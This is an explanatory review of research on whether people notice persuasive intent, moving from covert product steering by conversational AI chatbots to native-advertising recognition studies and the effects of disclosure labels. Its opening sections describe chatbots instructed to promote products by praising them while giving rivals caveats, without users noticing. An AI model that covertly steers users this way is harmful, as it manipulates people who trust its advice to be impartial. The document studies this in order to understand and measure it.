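# Measuring When Users Fail to Notice Persuasive Intent in Conversational AI

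## What does it mean to notice persuasive intent?

Persuasive intent in conversational AI is the aim of changing what a user believes or does, whether the chatbot's operator holds that aim or has written it into the chatbot's instructions. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT what to buy, how to vote and what to make of the news. An operator who gains from a particular answer can instruct the chatbot to lean towards it, and the user normally doesn't see the instruction. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products, and notes that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in those conversations.

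Marketing scholars and psychologists have studied for decades how shoppers recognise a sales tactic and how readers recognise an advertisement that resembles an article. Researchers who study steering, in which a chatbot pushes a user towards one option, product or opinion during a conversation, have borrowed much of their vocabulary from this work. Some of these terms fit well, but others need adjusting, starting with "notice".

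Suppose a woman tells an online bookshop's chatbot that she loved a quiet family saga and wants something similar for a long flight. The chatbot finds five ebooks. It calls the first one unforgettable, spends several sentences on why a reader with her taste will love it, and mentions how many people have rated it highly. It says the second may feel slow in the middle and the third suits readers who don't mind a bleak ending. It gives the last two a line of plot each. Every statement in the reply is true, but the shop has instructed the chatbot to promote the first book, and she buys it. In experiments by Salvi and colleagues, AI models instructed to promote certain books similarly praised those books and gave the others caveats or flat descriptions.

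### Four things a user can miss

First, the woman could fail to notice that the advice is slanted. The warnings in any one description look like candour, so she would have to compare all five and see that they differ in warmth, length and number of warnings, and that the books themselves don't account for the difference.

She could also sense a slant without being able to say which option it favours. In the bookshop case the favoured book is fairly obvious once she starts looking, but a chatbot could criticise three of the five and praise none. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and asked those who said yes to point out the promoted products. When a search page only placed sponsored books at the top, the people who reported bias picked out sponsored books hardly more often than chance. Either they sensed a slant they couldn't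 locate, or some of them were guessing when they reported bias.

She may notice that the chatbot favours the first book without recognising the intent behind the slant. She may attribute it to her own request, the book's good reviews, or a quirk of the software. These explanations are reasonable, because a chatbot with no commercial instructions will also favour some books over others. To recognise intent, she has to attribute the slant to someone who wants her to buy the book. Here that is the shop or the publisher, so the question doesn't depend on whether a language model can want anything.

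Surveys can blur the difference between noticing bias and noticing intent. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), participants who believed that a book assistant called ReadMentorAI had been trying to influence their choice then saw a second screen asking which book it was promoting, with the chance of a £2 bonus for a correct answer. A question about "bias or promotional steering" is vaguer than one about whether the assistant was trying to influence the user. A user who thinks the chatbot merely tends to favour bestsellers could reasonably say yes to the question about bias and no to the one about influence, so the two surveys would record opposite answers for the same opinion.

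Finally, she could miss the effect on her own choice. She might know that the shop is pushing the book, buy it, and feel sure that she would have picked it anyway. She might be right, but she can't check, because she never sees the choice she would have made after a neutral conversation. Researchers can estimate the effect for a group by comparing people who were exposed to the steering with similar people who weren't, but one person's report about her own case is a guess, and it probably understates the effect. In 2002, Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues described what they called an illusion of invulnerability. People tend to think they are more resistant to persuasion tactics than their peers, so they can learn that a tactic works on others and fail to apply the lesson to themselves.

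A user can meet a later one of the four without meeting those before it. For example, a shopper who reads a notice saying that the shop promotes selected titles knows about the intent before she has seen any slant. A cynic who assumes that every shopping chatbot is selling something will report an intent to persuade in every conversation. She will be right about the slanted conversations and wrong about the neutral ones, without having noticed anything in either. A useful definition of "noticing" therefore requires the user's belief to vary with whether the chatbot tried to persuade her.

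### Persuasion, manipulation and covert influence

Scholars disagree about what to call the bookshop's conduct. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe reserves "persuasion" for a deliberate and successful attempt to influence someone's state of mind through communication, while the person has some freedom to decide. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) starts from that definition. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) uses a looser one that covers any process of creating or changing emotions, thoughts or behaviour. If a chatbot drifts towards bestsellers without anyone intending it, it persuades its users under the looser definition but not under O'Keefe's, and there is no intent for them to notice.

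Most theorists put coercion at the opposite end from persuasion. A coercive speaker uses threats or power to leave the listener no acceptable alternative. Manipulation falls somewhere between, and theorists disagree about whether it requires concealment. The philosopher Daniel Susser and his colleagues define manipulation as covert influence that targets weaknesses in people's decision-making without their knowledge. Robert Noggle's account has two branches, trickery and pressure that stops short of coercion, and only trickery seems to need concealment. Muir and colleagues give the example of a friend who gets you to the pub, though you can't afford it, by implying that you would be a bad friend if you stayed at home. You know what the friend wants, so it would be hard to call this manipulation on Susser's account, but it could still count as pressure on Noggle's. Other scholars treat manipulation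 as one kind of persuasion, which rules out a sharp contrast between the two.

Ordinary people don't seem to link manipulation to concealment as closely as Susser does. Muir and colleagues asked 164 people in the United Kingdom to rate 40 influence techniques on two seven-point scales, one running from persuasion through manipulation to coercion and the other measuring how well the technique would hide the speaker's intentions. They found no reliable correlation between the two scales (r = −0.05), although they had expected people to rate the more hidden techniques as more manipulative or coercive. Participants rated being friendly and helpful as the most covert technique, with an average of 5.1 out of 7, followed by humour at 4.8, and placed both towards the persuasion end of the other scale. They rated threats as the most coercive technique and also the least covert, at 1.7.

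These ratings are limited evidence about noticing, because the instructions had already told participants that the imagined speaker was trying to get them to do something. Participants reported which techniques they thought would hide an intention, but none had the chance to miss one. Still, it is a little uncomfortable that friendliness and helpfulness top the list, since chatbots usually talk that way.

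Covert influence is a narrower idea than manipulation and carries less moral weight. Influence is covert when nobody discloses its aim to the user and the user doesn't recognise it. It isn't covert if the woman fails to notice a notice the shop printed, because the shop did disclose its aim, and it isn't covert for her if she works out the aim without a notice. The definition doesn't require a falsehood, a psychological weakness or a bad outcome, and the promoted book may well be the best of the five for a long flight.

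Among related commercial practices, native advertising is the best studied. It is paid content made to look like the editorial content around it, such as a sponsored article in a newspaper's usual layout and typeface. Research on it separates advertising recognition, which is realising that the item is an advertisement, from understanding of persuasive intent, which is realising that it is meant to change one's mind or behaviour. The two can have separate effects. This distinction is similar to the one between seeing that the chatbot favours a book and seeing why, but the match is loose. A sponsored article is a single item that a reader can classify correctly or incorrectly, whereas the bookshop conversation may contain no single sentence that anyone would call an advertisement.

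### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

Most of this research rests on a model that Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 1994. Earlier theories said much about what makes a message effective. In their abstract (reprinted in Oxford University Press' *Research Insights 10.1 The Persuasion Knowledge Model*), Friestad and Wright criticize those theories for ignoring what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to deal with them.

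In Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model, an agent tries to persuade a target. Both have goals, and both draw on three kinds of knowledge. If the target is a customer talking to a bookshop's chatbot, her topic knowledge is what she knows about novels, and her agent knowledge is what she believes about the shop and about chatbots. Her persuasion knowledge consists of her everyday theories about why people try to persuade, which tactics they use, how those tactics work on the mind, which of them are fair, and how one can respond. The agent also has topic knowledge and persuasion knowledge, along with knowledge of the target.

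The agent draws on all three when trying to persuade the target. The target observes some behaviour, compares it with what she remembers of past encounters, and decides whether somebody is trying to influence her. If she thinks so, she can ask what the motive is and whether the tactic is acceptable, and then choose a response. She also uses her other knowledge to make this judgment. If the woman had already read the first book and found it dull, the chatbot's enthusiasm would look odd to her even if she knew nothing about selling.

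The model centres on what Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning, in which the target comes to see behaviour she had taken at face value as a tactic. For example, a shopper meets several salespeople who all seem to share her hobbies, and at some point she begins to see this as a sales tactic. In the bookshop, the customer would first take the caveats as signs of an honest adviser and later see them as a way of running down the competition. Children mostly take such behaviour at face value until about the age of 11, when they begin to consider the motive behind it. Adults keep learning to recognise new tactics, from experience or from reading about them. It is uncertain how far lessons learned from salespeople carry over to other kinds of persuader, which matters a lot for chatbots.

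The target's response is called coping, which is a misleading word if it suggests self-defence. In the model, the target pursues her own goals, and a persuader can help her reach them. In 2004, Amna Kirmani and Margaret Campbell identified 15 strategies that shoppers use with salespeople. Some are used by a "sentry", who guards against unwanted influence, for instance by preparing beforehand or bringing a companion. Others are used by a "seeker", who tests the salesperson's expertise, directs them towards what she needs, or accepts help that suits her. Recognising persuasion doesn't have to make people distrustful, either. The four studies in *Beyond Skepticism* found that drawing on persuasion knowledge can make an agent more credible, contrary to the field's usual assumption that it makes people sceptical.

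So a purchase is poor evidence of whether a customer noticed the intent to persuade. The woman may notice it and still buy the book because it sounds good, while another customer may suspect nothing and reject the book because she dislikes the cover.

Friestad and Wright's model is meant to explain how people act once they believe that someone is trying to persuade them, whether or not that belief is true. To measure how often chatbot users detect real steering, researchers therefore also need an independent record of whether any steering occurred.

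### Why people who know about persuasion may not use the knowledge

Nearly every adult knows that shops want to sell things, but they may not think of it while a salesperson is talking to them. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argued that people apply their persuasion knowledge to a salesperson when they infer that a motive to persuade may lie behind the salesperson's behaviour. Whether they make that inference depends on how readily the motive comes to mind (its accessibility) and how much mental capacity they have to spare.

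Their experiments compared mentally busy targets with unoccupied observers. When an ulterior motive was highly accessible, both groups used it in judging the salesperson. When it was less accessible, the busy targets were less likely to use it and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did, because working out a hidden motive takes effort. Accepting a compliment takes very little effort, but asking why someone gave it is a second step, which a person occupied with her side of a conversation may never take.

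This matters for reading transcripts of AI conversations. A researcher checking the bookshop exchange for promotion is an unoccupied observer with a highly accessible motive in mind, and may find the steering obvious. The customer may not have been able to see it while trying to remember which novels she had already read. The experiments should be applied to AI with some caution, though, because they studied human influence agents. They also reported how sincere people judged those agents to be, which is less direct than asking people whether someone was trying to influence them.

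Several features of a conversation with a chatbot could plausibly keep users from applying their persuasion knowledge. These are hypotheses, and some hold up better than others on reflection.

Conventional online advertisements are separate from the material around them, so people can scroll past sponsored results, block them, or learn what they look like. Salvi and colleagues point out that in a chatbot the same model answers the question, selects the products and writes their descriptions. If shoppers have learned to recognise advertising by its place on the page, a conversation removes that cue. It also removes the means of comparison, because the customer sees one reply and doesn't know how warmly the chatbot would have described a different book if the shop had been promoting that one instead.

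Apparent impartiality may also matter. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a conversational system builds a relationship in which users see it as impartial and authoritative. In the 1994 model, this perception is part of the user's agent knowledge. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a reference tool, rather than a shop assistant, has no motive ready to attribute to it. But these beliefs can change quickly. If advertising in chatbots becomes common and people hear about it, a sales motive should come to mind more easily, and Salvi and colleagues expect that growing awareness may gradually raise detection.

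Tailoring a reply to the user can give her an innocent explanation for its slant. When a chatbot recommends a book "because you loved that quiet family saga", the customer can attribute its enthusiasm to what she said earlier, so she has less reason to look for another cause. This seems to be the biggest difference between a conversation and a newspaper page, which can't be adapted to what each reader says. Tailoring could also backfire, since a pitch that fits too neatly might make the user suspicious.

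The effect of mental load is the hardest of these to predict. Describing what one wants, reading the replies and comparing five books all take attention, as talking to a salesperson does. But customers using a chat can pause and scroll up to reread the caveats, which shoppers can't do in a face-to-face conversation. Typed conversation might therefore leave more capacity for suspicion than the salesperson experiments suggest.

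The eBook experiments do not confirm any particular item on this list, because they varied the models' instructions without controlling how much the models personalised or hedged in each conversation. To test how personalisation affects noticing, a researcher would have to keep the promotional slant constant and randomly vary only whether the reply refers to what the user has said.

### Criticisms and extensions

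The 1994 persuasion knowledge model has lasted well, though it explains little about mechanism. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) argue that the field has investigated effects that apply to traditional media advertising but lacks enough theory to explain them. They suggest looking to dual-process theories, which distinguish slow, effortful evaluation of a message from quick judgment based on surface cues and rules of thumb. They also want researchers to study content marketing, where a company publishes material that people might want for its own sake.

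The first suggestion matters for chatbots because the two kinds of processing predict different failures. If recognising intent always takes effortful reasoning about motives, tired or busy users will miss it, and more time or a simpler task should help them. If people mostly recognise intent by quick cues, such as a banner, a price in red or a pushy tone, even users with plenty of attention to spare may miss it in a polite paragraph without those cues. Campbell and Kirmani's results fit the first account when the motive was obscure. When it was obvious, busy people also took it into account, which looks more like the second. Both kinds of processing may be involved, and the heuristic-systematic model, a prominent dual-process theory, allows them to run at the same time.

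Vonschallen and colleagues object instead that Friestad and Wright had human persuaders in mind, and a human salesperson can't take on a new personality on instruction or retrieve large amounts of information mid-sentence. Their alternative, the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, starts with the AI agent, which has self-knowledge (its role and personality), user-knowledge (information about the person, from earlier data or from the conversation) and context-knowledge (the topic, the setting, and persuasion techniques). "Knowledge" here means information that shapes the system's output, whether it comes from training or from a prompt. This information drives the agent's persuasive behaviour, meaning the content and delivery of its messages. That behaviour affects the user's attitudes towards the message and the agent, and through those attitudes, what the user thinks, feels or does.

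In a preliminary test, Vonschallen and colleagues had 113 participants talk to an agent based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, about three resource-allocation decisions, in fitness, nutrition and investment. They varied the three kinds of knowledge through the agent's prompt. Giving the agent information about the user or the decision made participants shift more of their resources towards its recommendation, mainly by improving their attitude to the agent and, in turn, to its message. Giving it a more assertive and outgoing personality had no significant effect, though with so few participants the test could easily have missed a modest one. The researchers left the middle stage, the agent's behaviour, out of the formal test because they lacked reliable ways to measure it.

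The newer model gives a less detailed account of noticing than the one it challenges. It includes a user's "persuasion literacy" only as one background attribute among many, and the test measured compliance and attitudes, which don't show whether participants recognised what the agent was trying to do. The user-knowledge result gives some indirect support to the worry about replies fitted to the user, since the better-informed agent produced more personal arguments and people liked it more. However, people could have liked it more while being fully aware that it was trying to persuade them.

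Friestad and Wright explain what a target believes about the agent's motives, which doesn't require them to ask whether she is right. The newer model from Vonschallen and colleagues helps fill this gap by treating what the agent has been given as something the experimenter sets and writes down. Even a researcher must always partly infer a human salesperson's true motive. If the agent is a chatbot, the researcher can write the instruction to promote the first book, remove it for half the customers, and compare what the two groups believe.

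## How often do readers recognise native advertising?

Researchers have long been able to test whether readers recognise native advertising, because they know which articles companies paid for. They can show one group a paid article with its sponsorship label (a short mark such as "Sponsored") and another group the same article with a reporter's byline instead, then ask each group what it read. Roughly 7 to 22 percent of readers recognise a labelled article as advertising when asked an open question, but more than 60 percent may say yes when asked directly whether they noticed the sponsor.

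### Label wording and design

Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested whether readers recognise native advertising in two experiments, published in the *Journal of Advertising* (2016). In the first, 242 people read a page with two stories, one of them a native advertisement that quoted an executive of a fictitious company. The advertisement had twelve versions, combining four label wordings with three positions on the page. Only 17 people, or 7 percent, identified it as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. Readers were seven times more likely to recognise it when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used terms like "brand voice" or "presented by".

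That ratio is imprecise because it depends on so few people. If half the sample saw each kind of wording, roughly 15 of the 17 people saw the clear wording, and adding two more to the other 2 would have halved the ratio. On the same assumption, about 12 percent of those who saw the clear wording recognised the advertising.

A larger experiment produced a very similar result. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, used a representative sample of 800 US adults. Each read a 515-word article about smartphone banking, based on a real advertisement sponsored by Bank of America. The article appeared on a page from Vox, the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Most participants saw one of 24 labelled versions, and the rest saw the same text presented as ordinary journalism, with a reporter's byline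 and a display advertisement.

Afterwards, participants wrote down what they had been thinking about, did an unrelated task, and said whether there had been any advertising on the page. Those who said yes explained where they had seen it and why they thought it was advertising. Two coders counted an answer as recognition if it said that the article, or the whole page, was or seemed like advertising. By that standard, 9 percent of the people who saw a labelled version recognised it as advertising.

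The label's wording and design affected recognition. Recognition was 3.4 percent with "partner content", 9.8 percent with "sponsored content" and 12.0 percent with "paid advertisement from" the sponsor. It was 5.5 percent with small grey text and 11.0 percent with large text on a red box. Adding the bank's logo raised it from 6.6 to 10.5 percent, though that difference was clearly significant only after the researchers controlled for demographics. A publisher could therefore double or triple recognition by choosing a better label, but most readers would still not recognise the advertising.

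The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, tried changing several features at once. In *Blurred Lines*, a study its staff published in December 2017, 24 people looked at real search results and media pages while another 24 looked at versions with clearer labels, according to MediaPost's *FTC: 'Common Sense' Techniques Improve Ad Disclosures*. On Google, for example, a bright yellow "Ads" icon replaced the word "sponsored". Recognition rose by 21 percentage points overall, according to DWT's *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising* (2018), and by 10 to 45 points in 13 of the 17 advertising conditions, according to Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are*.

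These figures are gains, not recognition rates, so they can't be compared with the 7 and 9 percent above. In a group of 24, a ten-point gain is only two or three people. The researchers didn't ask most participants directly about advertising, relying instead on spontaneous comments, answers to general questions and eye movements (Loeb, 2018). The people running the sessions judged for themselves whether someone had recognised an advertisement, and they didn't test the individual changes for significance, as Covington's *FTC Studies Effectiveness of Disclosures in Contexts of Search Engines* (2018) points out. The study is decent evidence that a thorough redesign helps, but it provides almost no evidence about which part of the redesign is responsible.

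Many of its participants still missed some advertisements after the redesign, especially native ones in publications with a strong journalistic reputation. DWT reports that others thought any search result that promoted a business was an advertisement, even when nobody had paid for it.

### From label to recognition

A label only helps readers who see it, read it, understand it and connect it to the article, and some readers fail at each step.

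Many readers never look at the label that discloses a native ad. In Wojdynski and Evans's second experiment, which used eye tracking, 40 percent of viewers looked at a label at the top of the article, 90 percent at one in the middle and 60 percent at one at the bottom. Wojdynski and Evans found that visual attention mediated the effect of position on recognition, meaning that a better-placed label worked at least partly because more people looked at it. Position may not fully explain the differences, though. Netimperative, a marketing news site, describes the middle label as sitting in an outlined box, which might have attracted attention anywhere on the page.

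The poor result for labels at the top of the page seems to conflict with the FTC's redesigned pages, which placed labels above an advertisement or to its left. Both may be right, because someone scanning a list of search results passes the text above an item before reaching it, while someone opening an article may jump straight to the headline.

Only 17 percent of people in the eye-tracking experiment identified the article as advertising. If equal numbers saw each label position, about 63 percent looked at the label, so at most about a quarter of those who looked recognised the advertisement. An eye tracker can't distinguish someone who read the label from someone whose gaze passed over it, so it is hard to tell how many of the others didn't read the label and how many read it but didn't understand it.

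Part of the problem is that many readers don't understand what sponsorship notices mean. Keel (2021), in *Native Ads erkennen und beurteilen* ("Recognising and judging native ads"), surveyed 1,800 people in German- and French-speaking Switzerland. Each read two real native advertisements from news sites, one with its labels and one without. Keel then told them that the article was produced in cooperation with a named sponsor and asked what such a notice meant, allowing them to choose several answers. The most common answer, chosen by 41 percent, was that the sponsor had paid to have its logo placed beside the article. Only 26 percent chose the official arrangement, in which the sponsor proposes a topic and the media company writes the article.

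Plainer labels reduced readers' uncertainty but didn't eliminate it. When Keel asked participants how much control a client has over an item marked "Native Content", 55 percent said they couldn't judge. The figure fell to 21 percent for "Anzeige", the ordinary German word for an advertisement.

Readers who understand the label may still think it refers to something other than the article. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, 48 percent of all participants said there had been advertising on the page, but only 9 percent of those who saw a labelled version identified the article as the advertising. Few participants had been shown a display advertisement, since the labelled versions had an ordinary photograph in its place. An earlier experiment by Wojdynski, which the two researchers cite, suggests one explanation. Adding a sponsor's logo made people more likely to recognise the article as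 advertising, but also more likely to mistake the label itself for a display advertisement. Those readers knew that the label meant paid promotion but still took the article for journalism. The Swiss participants who thought the sponsor had bought only a place for its logo made much the same mistake.

Readers can also recognise an advertisement without using its label. *Native advertising in a mobile era* (Amazeen, 2021) tested parts of the Covert Advertising Recognition and Effects model, which Wojdynski and Evans proposed in 2020. In this model, recognition can be "top-down", from a label that identifies the content, or "bottom-up", from features of the message and its surroundings. Among Keel's participants who said they had noticed the sponsorship, 43 percent reported bottom-up recognition, attributing it at least partly to how the article treated its topic, though only 6 percent mentioned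 its language. However, people do not always report their own reasoning accurately, especially when the survey question has just revealed that the article was sponsored.

Amazeen's control groups provide a stricter test of whether readers can recognise advertising from its content alone. They read the same marketing copy as the other participants, including two mentions of the sponsor, but under the byline of a fictitious reporter. In an online experiment, 2 percent of them identified the article as advertising, compared with 20 percent of people who saw the label. In a small laboratory experiment, the figures were zero and 22 percent. Amazeen ran these comparisons to check that the labels had worked, but they also suggest that readers could rarely recognise these two articles as advertising from the text alone.

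Readers who recognise an advertisement don't necessarily understand its persuasive intent. Amazeen and Muddiman (2017), in *Saving media or trading on trust?*, warned some readers beforehand that someone other than the publisher had funded the content. Of the forewarned readers, 40 percent said that the page contained advertising, compared with 25 percent of the others. Among people who said so, though, the warning made no difference to how strongly they agreed that the article was trying to sell something or to improve their view of a company.

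### Why the rates differ

These studies used different questions, labels and readers, so their figures shouldn't be averaged.

| Study | Participants, including controls | What counted | Share among readers of the labelled article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojdynski and Evans, first experiment | 242 | Identified the article as advertising | 7% |
| Amazeen and Wojdynski | 800 US adults | Said the page had advertising and meant the article or the whole page | 9% |
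| Amazeen, online | 565 online workers | As above, or mentioned it when listing their thoughts | 20% |
| Amazeen, laboratory | 82 students | As above, or mentioned it when listing their thoughts | 22% |
| Amazeen and Muddiman | 443 online workers | Said the page had advertising, wherever it was | 34% |
| Keel | 1,800 Swiss residents | Said they had recognised that an outside organisation sponsored the article | 63% |

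The wording of the question probably explains much of this spread. Keel's question tells readers that an outside organisation sponsored the article, and someone who never considered the possibility can easily believe afterwards that she had known. Even if every answer is accurate, the 63 percent includes 15 percent who said they realised only at the very end, after reading the piece as ordinary news. Of the rest, 24 percent said they knew from the start and 24 percent said they realised while reading.

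A bare yes-or-no question about advertising has a different weakness, because some people answer yes when there is no advertising. Amazeen and Muddiman used a real Ben & Jerry's advertisement about turning ice cream into energy, and gave some participants a version without the brand or the label. Of these, 21 percent also said that the page contained advertising. This false alarm rate, the share of people who report an attempt to persuade them when there was none, makes the 34 percent in the table much less impressive. Some participants described banner advertisements that did not exist.

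Amazeen and Muddiman then looked at the reasons people gave. Of those who said they had seen advertising, 18 percent mentioned the label. The share rose to 60 percent when the researchers also accepted reasons such as the article's tone, the repeated brand name or the link to the sponsor's website. The recognition rate among everyone who read the sponsored version could therefore be reported as 34 percent if no reason is required, roughly 20 percent if any of the accepted reasons counts, or under 10 percent if only the label counts.

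Open questions can instead undercount recognition. Amazeen and Wojdynski concede that some participants may have understood "advertising" to mean only display advertisements. A reader who knew that a bank had paid for the article could then have answered no and been counted as failing to recognise it. The true recognition rate in their study is therefore probably somewhat above 9 percent, though it would take many such readers to bring it near Keel's figure.

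Recognition also varied between advertisements. Among the six that Keel tested, the share of people who missed the sponsorship ranged from 19 percent for a bank's article to 61 percent for a university of applied sciences' article on the news site Watson. The Watson article had a single notice outside the main text, and only 9 percent of its readers said they spotted the sponsorship at the start, even though the teaser on the overview page had already mentioned it. The publisher's reputation may also matter. In Amazeen and Muddiman's experiment, among people who reported seeing advertising, 67 percent of those who read the article on an invented news site gave a reason that pointed to the article itself, compared with 41 percent of those who read it on the *New York Times* or *Wall Street Journal* site. That fits the FTC's observation about trusted publications.

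Recognition varies markedly with readers' education. In Switzerland, 51 percent of people with only compulsory schooling missed the sponsorship, compared with 25 percent of university graduates and 18 percent of people who worked in media professions. Amazeen and Wojdynski likewise found that younger and better-educated Americans recognised the advertisement more often. Amazeen later recruited online workers partly because they tend to be young and educated, so the 20 percent recognition rate in that experiment is probably too high for the general public.

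The reader's device and attention also affect recognition, although the evidence is thin. In the laboratory experiment, Amazeen randomly assigned students to a phone or a desktop computer, and 5 percent of phone users recognised the advertisement, compared with 23 percent of computer users. The sample was 82 students, so these figures represent about two people and ten people. Amazeen also told some students to read carefully and others to read only as long as the article interested them. In the first group, 28 percent recognised the advertisement, compared with 8 percent in the second. But the second group seems to include the control participants, who had no label to find, which would explain part of the gap. The careful readers also knew they would be asked about the article's format and source, which hinted at what to look for. People reading the news at home get no such hint, and many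 of them use a phone.

### Research since 2023

Wojdynski expected recognition to change as native advertisements lost their novelty, and most of the data above dates from before 2020. More recent studies have tended to examine how people respond when they encounter a label, and they don't contradict the earlier findings. For example, *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* (2023) used an experiment with 133 people to study why labels change readers' responses to a brand.

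*Blending in or standing out?* (2025) comes closer to measuring whether people notice advertising. An eye tracker followed the gaze of 152 participants as they scrolled through mock Instagram feeds that mixed sponsored posts with ordinary ones. They spent less time on the sponsored posts. When they looked early at the disclosure or at a button inviting them to act, their attention to the rest of the post often dropped immediately. In interviews afterwards, some said they felt misled by how subtle the sponsored posts were, and others said they hadn't noticed the disclosures until late in their viewing.

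Regular Instagram users seem to have learned to recognise a sponsored post and dismiss it quickly, which complicates the idea that readers simply don't notice advertising. But gaze time doesn't measure how often people recognise an ad, and they might also look away from a sponsored post because it is dull. Ads are easier to recognise in the feed than in a news article because every post has the same layout and the advertising cues appear in familiar places.

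### From articles to chatbot answers

Some chatbot advertising will look much like native advertising. If an operator puts a sponsored product in its own labelled box beneath the answer, the evidence above applies with little adjustment. Some users will probably not look at the label, and more will probably miss it on phones. Vague terms like "partner" will probably alert fewer users than "advertisement". More users should notice a label within the text they are reading than one at the edge of the screen.

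The comparison is weaker when the operator's instruction shapes the whole answer, as in the bookshop conversation, because the paid part is not set apart from the rest. If a "sponsored" label appeared above that reply, the customer would still have to work out whether it referred to one book, the order of the list or the criticism of the others. Keel's participants had trouble saying what a sponsor had bought even when the sponsored item was a single article.

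Without a label, the customer can judge only by the content, and the results from Amazeen's control groups give little reason to expect her to recognise persuasion that way. Her task may be harder than theirs in one respect, because she asked for book recommendations and the subject of the reply won't seem odd. A bank's article on a news site can look out of place because of its subject, and Keel's participants mentioned the treatment of the topic more than any other content cue. The language of the reply could reveal the slant, but Keel's participants hardly ever mentioned language. However, unlike a reader of an article, she can ask follow-up questions and push back, and she may notice a clumsy sales pitch over several turns.

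The near-zero false alarm rates in Amazeen's experiments may not carry over to chatbots either. Participants in those experiments had to identify a particular article as advertising, and hardly anyone did so without a label to prompt them. Chatbot users have no such item to identify, and may reasonably call the advice "a bit salesy" whether or not anyone has instructed the chatbot to sell. Chatbot experiments therefore need a neutral comparison group even more than Amazeen's did.

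## What do disclosure labels on sponsored content change?

Regulators require sponsorship labels so that people can judge paid content for what it is. The recognition rates for native advertising don't measure how readers respond once they recognise an advertisement. To find out, researchers compare what people think of the same content with and without its label.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 473 such results from 61 papers and 57 separate data sets. It counts brand placements, advertorials, paid mentions in blogs and advergames (games built around a brand) as sponsored content. It expresses each result as a correlation between the label and an outcome. Zero means the two groups scored the same on average, and a positive number means the labelled group scored higher. If the groups are equal in size,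 a correlation of 0.10 is a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread), and 0.25 is a gap of about half a standard deviation.

| Outcome | Data sets | Results | Average correlation with the label | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the content as advertising | 19 | 50 | 0.255 | Yes |
| Understanding of persuasive intent | 17 | 63 | 0.257 | Yes |
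| Resistance (scepticism, feeling deceived) | 10 | 32 | 0.110 | Yes |
| Credibility of the source or message | 26 | 82 | −0.132 | Yes |
| Attitude to the brand | 33 | 89 | −0.108 | Yes |
| Recognising the brand when shown it | 4 | 6 | 0.286 | Yes |
| Recalling the brand unaided by its name | 12 | 31 | 0.104 | No |
| Attention | 6 | 14 | 0.106 | No |
| Attitude to the advertisement | 8 | 13 | −0.060 | No |
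| Evaluation of the source | 11 | 27 | −0.054 | No |
| Behavioural intention, such as intending to buy | 19 | 66 | −0.023 | No |

Labels had their largest effect on whether people knew what they were looking at. Their effect on what people thought of the brand was less than half as large, and they had almost no effect on what people said they would do.

Even the effect on recognition is easy to overestimate. In Amazeen's online experiment, recognition rose from 2 percent without a label to 20 percent with one. Assuming equal group sizes, that difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, slightly above the average in the table, even though four in five readers who were shown the label missed the advertisement.

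### Recognition and understanding have separate effects

Eisend and colleagues also fitted a path model to examine how a label produces these effects. The model is a set of equations in which the label affects some variables and those variables affect others. Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations one variable changes when the variable before it rises by one standard deviation and the rest stay constant.

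A disclosure label raises recognition of advertising by 0.255 and directly raises understanding of persuasive intent by 0.182. Each one-unit increase in recognition raises understanding by 0.294, since people usually have to see that something is an advertisement before they think about its purpose. The label's total effect on understanding is therefore 0.182 + (0.255 × 0.294), or about 0.257, as shown in the table. Less than a third of this effect comes through recognition.

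Recognizing sponsored content as advertising and understanding its persuasive intent had different effects. Counting every path through the model, recognition raised brand recall by 0.363, but its effect on brand attitude was indistinguishable from zero (−0.023). Understanding persuasive intent lowered brand attitude by 0.326 and had no reliable effect on recall (0.054). People who understood the intent resisted more (0.373) and found the source or message less credible (−0.255), and lower credibility was associated with a worse opinion of the brand.

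The researchers explain the first pattern by priming, in which a label draws attention to the brand, so people process it more and remember it better. They explain the second by "flexible correction", in which people who suspect an attempt to persuade them adjust their opinion to cancel its influence. The results only partly fit the second theory, because the researchers expected from earlier work on flexible correction that understanding would also reduce memory for the brand, and it didn't.

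Recognition has almost no total effect on attitude (−0.023) because its opposing effects nearly cancel. The published coefficients imply that recognition lowers attitude by about 0.096 (0.294 × 0.326) by increasing understanding, so the remaining routes must raise it by about 0.07. If recognition doesn't lead to any further thought about intent, the model predicts a slightly better opinion of the brand, partly because people remember it.

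Suppose a man reads an article about a new running shoe, sees that it is labelled "sponsored" and recognises it as advertising. A week later, in a shop, he remembers the shoe's name. The label helped him recognise the advertisement, but it did not protect him from its influence, and it may even have helped the manufacturer. Eisend and colleagues draw a similar lesson for advertisers, advising them to use labelled content to make new brands known and other formats to improve a brand's image. A regulator who tests only whether people recognise a labelled advertisement could approve a label that gives them no protection.

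The model's estimates are less certain than their decimal places make them look. Experimenters assigned the label at random, but they didn't assign recognition or understanding, so those later steps rest on correlations between people's answers. Someone who already dislikes a brand may be quicker to see a motive behind its article. Some of the links also rest on little data. The link between recognition and understanding comes from four results and 689 people, and the link between understanding and resistance comes from three results. The researchers also counted "suspicion of ulterior motive" as a measure of understanding. Suspicion is already a kind of distrust, so it would be expected to go with lower credibility. A neutral test of whether people know what an article is for might predict their opinions less well.

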